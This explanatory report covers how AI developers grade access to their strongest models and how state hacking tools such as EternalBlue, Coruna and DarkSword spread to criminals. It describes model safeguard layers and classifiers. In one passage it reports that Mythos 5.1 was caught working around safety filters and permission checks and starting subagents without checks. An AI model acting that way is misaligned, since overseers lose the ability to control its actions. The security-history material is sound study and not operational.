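# Who gets unrestricted versions of the most capable AI models, and how access spreads to criminals and hacktivists

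## What an unrestricted model is and who can hold one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which take in and produce text, and can also write software, operate a computer and carry out long tasks with little supervision. During 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began to offer their strongest models in versions with different levels of safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse dangerous requests or stop it from completing them. The public gets the version with the most safeguards, users whom the developer has checked get one with fewer, and some government bodies get one with fewer still.

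The main reason is computer security. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an intruder break in, and developers have tried to help owners first. Other people may still get comparable abilities later through release, sale, leaks, theft or independent development. This process is called diffusion.

An unrestricted version of a model is one with some or all of its safeguards removed or relaxed. Such versions vary widely, and the differences come from how developers build a model.

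### How one trained model becomes several products

Training begins with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network text and adjusts the weights until it predicts well what comes next. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, the text came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The resulting raw model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it has not been trained to help users or to refuse requests, and it is awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions, since either is a plausible continuation.

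Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions. People or other models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the ratings reflect only usefulness, this produces a "helpful-only" model, which attempts almost anything the user asks. Developers use such versions for testing because a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done. Anthropic, for example, tested the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on automated influence campaigns.

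For a public product, the developer also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which changes the weights. It then adds filters, which are separate programs on its servers that inspect the traffic. In Fable 5.1, a small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags conversations that look related to hacking. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the detector's together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Finally, the developer monitors accounts by storing conversations for a time and searching them for misuse. For Mythos models, the default storage period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later release.

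Fable and Mythos are the same model with identical weights, and differ only in the layers around those weights. Fable, the public version, offers the new model's abilities for most purposes, but its layers greatly limit its use for hacking. Fable 5.1's filters fired consistently across all the hacking tests Anthropic tried, so the company puts its hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.8, an older model.

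Mythos is not a helpful-only model. Anthropic writes in one passage of the system card that Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards, but in Anthropic's own tests the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. This is probably because the refusal training is in the weights, which both versions share. Calling a model "unrestricted" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which layers of safeguards are missing.

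### Why a developer can grade hosted access but not downloaded weights

Users of a hosted model never hold its weights, which stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. They send requests to the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Each request comes from an account, and each account has an access tier that determines which model the user gets and which safeguards apply. The same weights can therefore serve a bank's security team and a schoolchild at the same time under different safeguards. Safeguards can also vary by request. A user whom OpenAI has approved for Daybreak, its suite of tools for security work, still gets the standard refusals unless the relaxed mode is on for that request.

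A developer can withdraw access it has granted in this way. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company can narrow or withdraw a user's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In 2026 Anthropic also made a whole model, Mythos 5, unavailable, then restored it to a set of US organisations once the US government had approved.

Developers do not always use this power carefully. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, studied outside evaluators' access to closed models, drawing on three workshops with 39 experts. It found no standard procedure for revoking access, so evaluators who no longer need it may keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

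Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, with no account, no outside filter and no log that the developer could read. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but the holder can undo this with further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer cannot recall the copies. The same would be true of a closed model's weights if someone stole them.

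Access tiers therefore restrict an ability only until a comparable model is available to everyone. The capability lag is the time from when an ability first appears in a restricted or closed model to when anyone can get a comparable model.

### The possible holders, from the inside out

The first holders are the developer's own staff, who between them can access every version, including the raw model, helpful-only variants and snapshots from the middle of training. They and the automated systems they run also use new models before anyone else. Those systems count as separate holders because a model working inside the company may act in ways nobody there intended. In rare cases, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks. These cases, together with a few in which it started subordinate agents without permission checks, made up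 less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Government testers receive models to evaluate them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this work. NIST said in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), says it can switch off developers' hacking filters for its tests. Few other governments have such access. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing when the company announced it in April 2026.

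Government users want the model for their own work, which may include intelligence and military operations. Some apply for access, as companies do. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams (staff who attack their own side's systems to test them), and OpenAI has a separate application form for governments. Others negotiate contracts that determine what they receive.

Vetted organisations are mostly security firms, operators of critical infrastructure and companies with security teams. They apply through a trusted access programme, in which a developer checks users and relaxes safeguards for those who pass. Approved organisations get a strong model that will help with work such as analysing malicious software or, at higher tiers, breaking into systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data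 at every tier, and OpenAI warns that some safeguards can apply even at Daybreak Red, the more permissive of its two approved tiers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also describes an indirect route, in which business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product named Claude Security without passing the checks for the model itself.

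Verified individuals, such as independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain free software, can apply only for the lowest of the relaxed tiers at both companies. They show a government identity document, and since September 2026 OpenAI has also required them to log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Those who do not comply return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

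The public gets the version with all the safeguards on, and most people seldom notice them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said under 5% of sessions set off a filter, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

The last group is people the developer has refused. An applicant who fails Anthropic's checks can still use the public models and may apply again after seven days, but someone a developer bars altogether gets no access from it. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that build on its newest models, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* gave blocking malicious developers and those based in "rogue" countries as one expected reason. People who are barred have to look for another supplier, an open-weight model or somebody else's account.

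### Attackers, flaws and patches

The attackers whom developers have in mind fall into three groups, which differ in what they want and in what they can afford.

| Attacker | Aim | Money | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actors: intelligence services, military units and their contractors | Secrets, sabotage, preparation for war; for a few states, also revenue | Public budgets, enough to develop or buy rare tools | Months or years inside one network |
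| Criminals | Profit, through theft, fraud or extortion | Earlier proceeds, spent where they bring a return | Limited; a hard target sends them to an easier one |
| Hacktivists: people or groups who attack computer systems for a political cause | Attention, embarrassment or disruption | Usually little | Short campaigns, often timed to events |

The categories of state, criminal and hacktivist overlap, since some hacktivist groups are fronts for states and some criminals work part-time for a government. The distinction still matters for access, because a state that a developer shuts out can pay for a substitute or try to steal the weights. Hacktivist groups mostly lack skill, so a model that supplies it cheaply would probably help them more than it would help an intelligence service.

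All of them need a way in, often a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner does not intend, and a patch is the maker's repair. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 found ways to crash version 147 of the browser Firefox. The flaws behind those crashes were zero-days until Mozilla, the browser's maker, released a patch in version 148. Anyone who stayed on version 147 remained exposed.

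Anthropic used these same crashes to test how well later models could turn a crash into an exploit, in this case code that would read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model made 250 attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. The test ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the surrounding defences, so a success does not show that the model could break into a real user's machine. The results do suggest that turning a known flaw into an exploit has become easy for a strong model.

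Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a flaw, but defenders then write a patch while attackers write an exploit. Attackers can sometimes start from the patch, since it shows where the flaw was. In explaining Fable 5's filters, Anthropic argued that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, a view long held among security specialists. This is true only if the owners of the affected systems install the patches.

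Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Exploit development is high-risk dual use, and the company says that legitimate and harmful cases differ only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A filter that sees only the conversation cannot verify either. As a proxy, Fable 5.1 permits searches for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, and blocks them in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. The proxy is rough because anyone can read the source code of open-source software.

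### Why hacking ability drives the tiers, and where biology comes in

If context determines whether a request is harmful, a developer has reason to check the person as well as the request. In April 2026, OpenAI shifted its emphasis from restricting what its models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). This approach suits computer security unusually well because many people need the dangerous functions for their daily work, and a flat ban would block them. Defenders also benefit from a period of privileged access, because a patch, once installed, closes the flaw for good.

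Biology fits this pattern less well, because a pathogen cannot be patched as software can. It was nevertheless an earlier concern, and the safeguards and access controls in Anthropic's 2025 report on "AI Safety Level 3" were a response to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. In December of that year the British institute found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company runs a separate verification programme for life scientists, and approval for security work does not remove the biology filters.

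The value of these arrangements depends on who decides, how long a restriction lasts and what the delay achieves. Developers write the rules but do not decide alone. Anthropic, for example, reviews every application for its highest security tier in collaboration with the US government. How long a restriction matters depends on what everyone else can get. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it just before then would have given an attacker a great advantage, but finding it now gives no advantage because every scanner detects it.

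The delay is meant to give defenders time to use a capability before attackers have a comparable one. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks doubts that a small group can do much with that time. He told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry." Giving more defenders access would answer his objection, but each one added is another account that an attacker could steal or misuse.

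## How state hacking tools reached criminals and hacktivists before AI

Intelligence services restricted access to hacking tools long before AI developers did. A service has to keep a zero-day exploit secret because a patch would make it useless against updated machines. Several such tools got out anyway. The spread of two of them is documented well enough to date: EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones.

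### EternalBlue

EternalBlue uses a flaw in Windows network file sharing. An attacker can run code on a machine by sending it specially crafted messages, without any action by its user. The NSA found the flaw and built an exploit for its own operations instead of telling Microsoft, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years.

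The NSA lost EternalBlue to the Shadow Brokers, a group that began publishing stolen NSA tools in 2016 and whose members nobody has publicly identified. In January 2017 the group posted screenshots of a set of Windows tools that included EternalBlue. Russo points out that from then on the NSA knew the flaws behind those tools could become public at any time. Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly patches in February and repaired the flaw that EternalBlue used on 14 March. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reports that Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, said the NSA had warned Microsoft. Ullrich (2017), in *ETERNALBLUE*, noticed at the time that Microsoft did not say who had reported the flaws and marked them as not used in exploits. Users therefore had little reason to install the patch quickly.

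On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the working code. The security firm Proofpoint found that by 2 May at the latest, less than three weeks later, criminals were using the leaked exploits to hijack computers and mine cryptocurrency on them. WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, followed on 12 May. It was also a worm, so each infected machine searched for other vulnerable machines and installed a copy on them. It reached more than 230,000 computers, according to Virus Bulletin (2018). The US and British governments later attributed it to North Korea.

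NotPetya struck on 27 June. Both governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. It entered networks through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread using EternalBlue and passwords taken from infected machines. The passwords let it reach computers that had been patched against EternalBlue. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

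The exploit was still useful more than two years after the patch, when about a million internet-connected machines remained vulnerable, according to SentinelOne.

### Coruna

An iPhone is harder to break into than a Windows computer was in 2017. An attacker needs one exploit to run code in the browser, then others to escape the browser's restrictions and take control of the operating system, iOS. Together, these exploits are called a chain. The exploit kit Coruna contains 23 exploits in five chains and works against iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). When a phone loads a web page with the kit hidden in it, the kit identifies the phone's model and iOS version and picks the exploits that work on it.

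Google saw three users of Coruna in 2025. The last column below shows the time since 22 January 2024, when Apple fixed the browser flaw that Coruna used to get into the newest phones it could attack.

| When Google saw it | User | Phones attacked | Age of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | A few chosen targets | About 13 months |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhones in one region that visited hacked Ukrainian websites | About 18 months |
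| End of 2025 | UNC6691, a financially motivated group operating from China | Any vulnerable iPhone, anywhere, that opened one of many fake finance websites | About 23 months |

As the kit aged, its users targeted more people. Spies limit their targets partly because they would lose the exploit if they were discovered. A thief with a two-year-old kit has less to protect and earns more with every extra victim. The group in China was also careless with the kit. It once put the debugging version online, which exposed the developers' internal names for the exploits and let Google learn the name Coruna.

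The software the kit installed had also changed. On the phones that the group in China attacked, Google found software that searched images and notes for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets and interfered with more than a dozen wallet apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits were in native English, because someone had added a different developer's theft software to the exploits.

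The phone security firm iVerify counted at least 42,000 affected devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. Google gave no total to compare with this. Google's dates show when it detected each user of the kit, who may have acquired it well before then. Google said it was "unclear" how the kit changed hands, but pointed to an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits.

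### Who built Coruna

Google did not say who built Coruna. iVerify and press reports attribute it to the United States, with varying certainty. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states in its summary box that Coruna was built in the United States, but the text below calls this "very likely", and the company told CyberScoop only that it had "some evidence" of a leaked US government framework. Slashdot's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, which summarises a WIRED report, says the kit "possibly" originated with a US government contractor.

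iVerify's case rests partly on the code's style, which its co-founder Rocky Cole found elegant, with comments reminiscent of inside jokes among American defence programmers. That is weak evidence, since several US allies also employ programmers whose first language is English. Stronger technical evidence links Coruna to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian security firm Kaspersky discovered on its own staff's phones and disclosed in 2023. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that first appeared in that campaign. Shared flaws alone prove little, because the details had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them, so Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the code itself. It found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that four others came from the same code base, two of them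 written after Triangulation became public. Kaspersky (2026) said in a statement that it was confident one author had created both sets of exploits.

This ties Coruna to Triangulation but leaves open who ran Triangulation. The Russian government blamed the United States, and the NSA declined to comment.

Coruna may have been among the hacking tools that Peter Williams, a former manager at Trenchant, stole from his employer and sold to a Russian broker. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison for the sales on 24 February 2026, a week before Google's report. Trenchant, part of the defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits only to the US government and its allies. The timing and the Russian buyer are consistent with a link to Coruna, but it is unproven. The court records do not name the tools, and the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced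 to 87 Months* does not mention Coruna.

### DarkSword

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google described a second iPhone kit, DarkSword. It uses fewer flaws than Coruna (six) and works on fewer versions of iOS (18.4 to 18.7), but its flaws were much more recent when it spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its use from November 2025, first against Saudi users, then by customers of the Turkish surveillance firm PARS Defense in Turkey and Malaysia, and then by UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had earlier used Coruna. Three of the six flaws were zero-days when attackers used them, and Apple fixed the last one in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026). The kit also needed two flaws in the kernel, the core of iOS, which Apple had fixed in November 2025, so it failed on phones with that month's updates.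 By January 2026, within three months of those fixes, several unrelated groups were using the kit.

Some of these users clearly did not fully understand the code they were using. The group attacking Saudi phones used a loader that served the same exploit regardless of which iOS version it detected. UNC6353 wrote in a Russian code comment that it was applying one setting even though the setting might no longer be needed.

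Within a week of the disclosure, a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Specialists disagreed about the danger. According to CyberScoop, some urgently warned of mass attacks, while others said the iPhone's defences remain excellent. Later evidence partly supports both views. Antipov (2026), in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*, reported in August that seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code. By November, criminals after passwords or cryptocurrency accounted for three-quarters of iVerify's detections, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). The firm also estimated about one spyware infection per 1,000 of the consumer iPhones it monitors. If iVerify's customers are at all typical, even that low rate means a great many infected phones.

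Criminals also reached more people by buying online advertising. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that sent anyone who tapped an advert to a page carrying kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. Roshan and Stein tied more than 480 domains to the operation between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Espionage continued at the same time. In September a Ukrainian government agency was still listing DarkSword among the tools used against Ukrainians, according to *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026).

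### How the tools changed hands

A public leak changes the most at once, because it makes an exploit free and attackers only need the skill to adapt it, not to build one. DarkSword was easy to adapt because its developers wrote all of it in JavaScript, the ordinary language of web pages, and one sample that Google analysed still contained explanatory comments. After a leak, the number of possible attackers and victims depends mainly on how many machines lack the patch. Jacobs, in *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*, reports that researchers estimated 220 to 270 million iPhones were running older software when DarkSword was disclosed.

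Theft by an insider spreads a tool more quietly. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams, an executive there, copied it to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker under a false name. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports prices of about $240,000 for the first tool in 2022, $2 million for one in December 2023 and $500,000 for one in June 2025. The contracts promised more than $4 million in total for eight components, and the theft cost his employer an estimated $35 million. When Trenchant discovered a leak in October 2024, it had Williams oversee the inquiry.

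The buyer, a Russian broker called Operation Zero, paid Williams part of the price once it had confirmed that the code worked and more if it kept working. In one contract, Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Exploits lose value over time and cost nothing to copy, so a holder whose best customers have moved on has a strong incentive to resell to someone with lower standards. Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a US Treasury statement quoted by MeriTalk. Williams continued selling even after he noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold.

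The same market may supply both governments and criminals. Operation Zero's clients include the Russian government, and the Treasury sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, an alleged associate of the company whom the Treasury believes to be a member of the Trickbot criminal gang. It has not said that Trickbot received the tools. iVerify estimates that about half a dozen iPhone hacking kits are in circulation on the second-hand market at any time, and the mobile security firm Lookout described a verified pipeline of recent exploits to financially motivated groups. Both firms sell protection against such kits, but Google, which reported who used the kits and when, also inferred from the evidence that a second-hand market exists.

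Some victims obtain the tools used against them. A spy has to send an exploit to a machine to attack it, and a victim who records the traffic may get a copy. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, had used a variant of an NSA tool in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec suggested that Buckeye might have rebuilt it from captured traffic. Defenders also recover tools from live attacks. When Google published its Coruna report, some of the websites delivering the kit were still running, and Kaspersky used them to download and decrypt every component. Anyone with comparable skill could have done the same. Recovering a tool this way costs no money but takes considerable expertise, so by itself it creates few new attackers.

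Attackers can also build an exploit from a patch by comparing the repaired program with the old one. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a 2008 paper by David Brumley and colleagues, showed that a computer could do much of this work for several Microsoft programs. Such an exploit is never a zero-day and works only on machines without the patch, but attackers can make it without a leak, a thief or a broker. Three of DarkSword's six flaws were not zero-days when attackers first used them, though Google does not say how the developers learned of those three.

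Commercial security tools reach criminals more directly. Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge released in 2012, lets a security team imitate an intruder who is already inside a network by controlling infected machines, moving between them and hiding the traffic. A licence cost about $3,500 per user per year, and the vendor checked its customers. Criminals avoided both the fee and the checks by using pirated copies. Proofpoint counted 161% more attacks using Cobalt Strike in 2020 than in 2019, and Russian intelligence used it in the SolarWinds espionage campaign of the same period. In 2021 a disgruntled member of the Conti ransomware gang published the gang's training manuals, which reduced the skill needed to use the tool by explaining it step by step.

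Unlike the exploits, Cobalt Strike does not depend on one unpatched flaw, so it remains useful. But its users need control servers, which investigators can find. In June 2024 police forces and companies in several countries reported 690 addresses running unauthorised copies, and internet providers had taken down 593 within a week. Fortra, the current vendor, said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% over two years. Vetting customers had not kept the tool from criminals, but persistent action afterwards made it harder for them to use.

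### Hacktivists

Google, iVerify and Kaspersky don't mention hacktivists in their accounts of who used Coruna. An exploit that silently copies passwords is of limited use to a group that wants attention. Hacktivists usually use a cruder method, flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding. The March 2026 issue of The CyberWire that covered Coruna also had a headline about pro-Iranian hacktivists doing this.

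Hacktivists have adopted ransomware written by criminals. In September 2022 an aggrieved developer leaked the builder for LockBit 3.0, a program that lets its user assemble a working copy of the gang's ransomware by choosing a few settings. Head Mare, a group that attacks organisations in Russia and Belarus, was using LockBit by 2023, along with Babuk, another criminal program whose code had leaked. Kaspersky described Head Mare in a 2024 report as a hacktivist group that also demands ransoms. The builder spared the group the hardest part of the work, writing encryption that victims cannot undo, but the group still had to break into their systems.

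Attackers can disrupt industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and machines, without first obtaining an exploit. In September 2022 a group named GhostSec said it had taken over 55 controllers in Israel. The security firm OTORIO concluded from the published evidence that the devices were reachable from the internet and probably had default or common passwords. The group had reached the controllers' administration pages, where it could disrupt the controllers but not directly control the industrial process.

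A similar attack in the United States turned out to involve a state. In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made it display an anti-Israel message. The device was Israeli-made, and many of the same type still had the factory password, 1111. The US government attributed the campaign to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and in February 2024 put sanctions on six of their officials. The activist name gave Iran publicity and some deniability. Because of such names, a count of hacktivist attacks will include some by state employees who could have used better tools but did not need them.

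### Whether states usually come first

People who follow these cases often say that states develop a capability first, criminals get it a few years later, and hacktivists get it last. Coruna fits the part about states and criminals. So do the economics, since an iPhone exploit chain takes rare skill and a great deal of money to build, and governments and their suppliers are the main buyers.

EternalBlue fits the pattern of tools passing from states to criminals less well. Once the code was public, criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency before it was used in WannaCry and NotPetya, attacks officially attributed to two different states. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, the order was reversed from the start. Criminals used it as a zero-day against financial traders from April 2023. That October, Google reported that Russian and Chinese state groups had used it after it was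 patched. The hacktivist group Head Mare used it later.

Three young Americans, not a government, wrote the Mirai malware in 2016, partly to knock rival Minecraft game servers offline. It took over cameras and home routers by trying a short list of factory passwords, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. One of the three published the source code that September. In 2024 the FBI took control of a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices running a modified version of Mirai. The bureau said a Chinese company operated the network for state-backed hackers.

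States also buy tools from criminals, often because they are cheap and make attacks harder to attribute. Sandworm, the Russian military unit behind NotPetya, has used DarkCrystal, a remote-control program that criminals sold on Russian-language forums at about $6 for two months. Even a state hacking group with its own developers can prefer a widely used tool, because finding it on a victim's machine doesn't identify the attacker.

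Hacktivists have also supplied hacking tools to criminals and state spies. In July 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published its files as a political protest, including a zero-day exploit for the Flash browser add-on. Criminals added the exploit to their exploit kits within days, and Chinese espionage groups used it too.

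Rare and expensive exploits generally start with states, but a group's skill and resources are a poor guide to whether it will get them next. After a leak, motive and spare time seem to matter more. Criminals also don't adopt everything that states build. They used the same Windows shortcut flaw as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, but had no use for the code that attacked the centrifuges.

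### How long the delay lasts

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 zero-day exploits and found that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used a different set of flaws and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20%. *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, used records from 11 million computers and found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

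These three studies measure secrecy, rediscovery and the surge after disclosure. None measures the time between a state's first use of a tool and a criminal's, which would require knowing when the state began using it in secret.

These cases give rough estimates of how long hacking tools take to spread, and the estimates depend heavily on where the count begins. Google saw criminals using Coruna about ten months after its first known user. But the kit checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors released in autumn 2023, so Kaspersky infers that development of that version ended around December 2023. Counting from then, the interval is about two years. The underlying framework took six years or more, since the oldest infections in Operation Triangulation date from 2019. The NSA had EternalBlue for over five years, if the Washington Post's account is right, and the exploit reached criminals within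 18 days of publication. DarkSword was on GitHub about four months after it was first seen.

These tools are all known because they escaped and someone discovered them. An exploit that a government used for years and then quietly retired would leave no public record, and RAND's figure of 6.9 years suggests that there are many such exploits. Averaging the famous cases would therefore make diffusion look more certain, and probably faster, than it is.

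## 2019 to 2025: the first plans for withholding and grading access

Intelligence services keep their hacking tools secret by default, whereas AI researchers in the 2010s usually published a trained model along with the paper about it. OpenAI broke with that practice in 2019, and over the next six years developers and policy researchers worked out most of the ideas behind today's access tiers.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

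On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing as the misuses that worried the company, but did not list breaking into computers.

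OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only that fewer organisations would do so at first, leaving time for debate. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative, with some claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

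In May OpenAI settled on two mechanisms. Under "staged release" it would publish larger and larger versions and look for misuse after each one. Under "partnership-based sharing" it gave the two largest versions to selected partners in AI and security, while the public got one with 345 million parameters. OpenAI justified the public release partly on the grounds that many others could already train a model of that size.

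In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. It later explained that it had seen no significant misuse of the smaller versions it had released earlier. That is hard to interpret, because the model may have been too weak to be much use to people with bad intentions.

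OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights in June 2020 and offered only an API, which began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few organisations could run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes OpenAI's fuller explanation of the third reason, which was that it found it hard to predict how people would use its models, so it thought it safer to start small and broaden access over time.

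Commercial and safety reasons both favoured the same decision, so it is hard to say how much safety counted. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI learned from hosting the model that misuse often took forms other than those it had feared most, according to its *Language model safety and misuse*, which looks back on about two years of the API.

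### Structured access and the LLaMA leak

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general proposal. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, pointed out that AI software is both information and a tool, and that people can use a tool remotely without owning it. Researchers had treated the software as information, to be either published or kept secret. If people use it remotely, the developer must limit what they do with it and stop them from escaping those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Users find it much harder to escape the limits when the system runs on the developer's own servers, so Shevlane favoured cloud services.

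Some developers took a middle course, giving the weights to selected people or planning to publish them after a trial period. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The better-known leak came the next year, after Meta announced in February 2023 a family of language models called LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. This could have happened even if Meta checked applicants carefully, because a single approved recipient was enough to leak the weights.

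Other people built on the leaked weights within days. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. The same month a Stanford group trained the smallest one on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's hosted models. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and followed instructions reasonably well. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It also exposed a weakness in structured access, because some of the abilities of OpenAI's model had passed to a model that anyone could run, even though nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights.

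LLaMA was weaker than the best hosted models of the time, and the leak did little visible harm. But the leak showed that a developer who gives weights to selected people cannot control who gets them after that.

### Access and performance effects

Even without leaks, capabilities spread because they get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

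In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing, and the hardware of the day converts the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). The algorithms of the day then convert the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). They call the combined function from spending to performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)), compute efficiency. Since chips and algorithms both improve, the same spending buys more performance each year.

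This has two consequences. The "access effect" is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The "performance effect" is that every actor, including those already ahead, can get better performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else follows.

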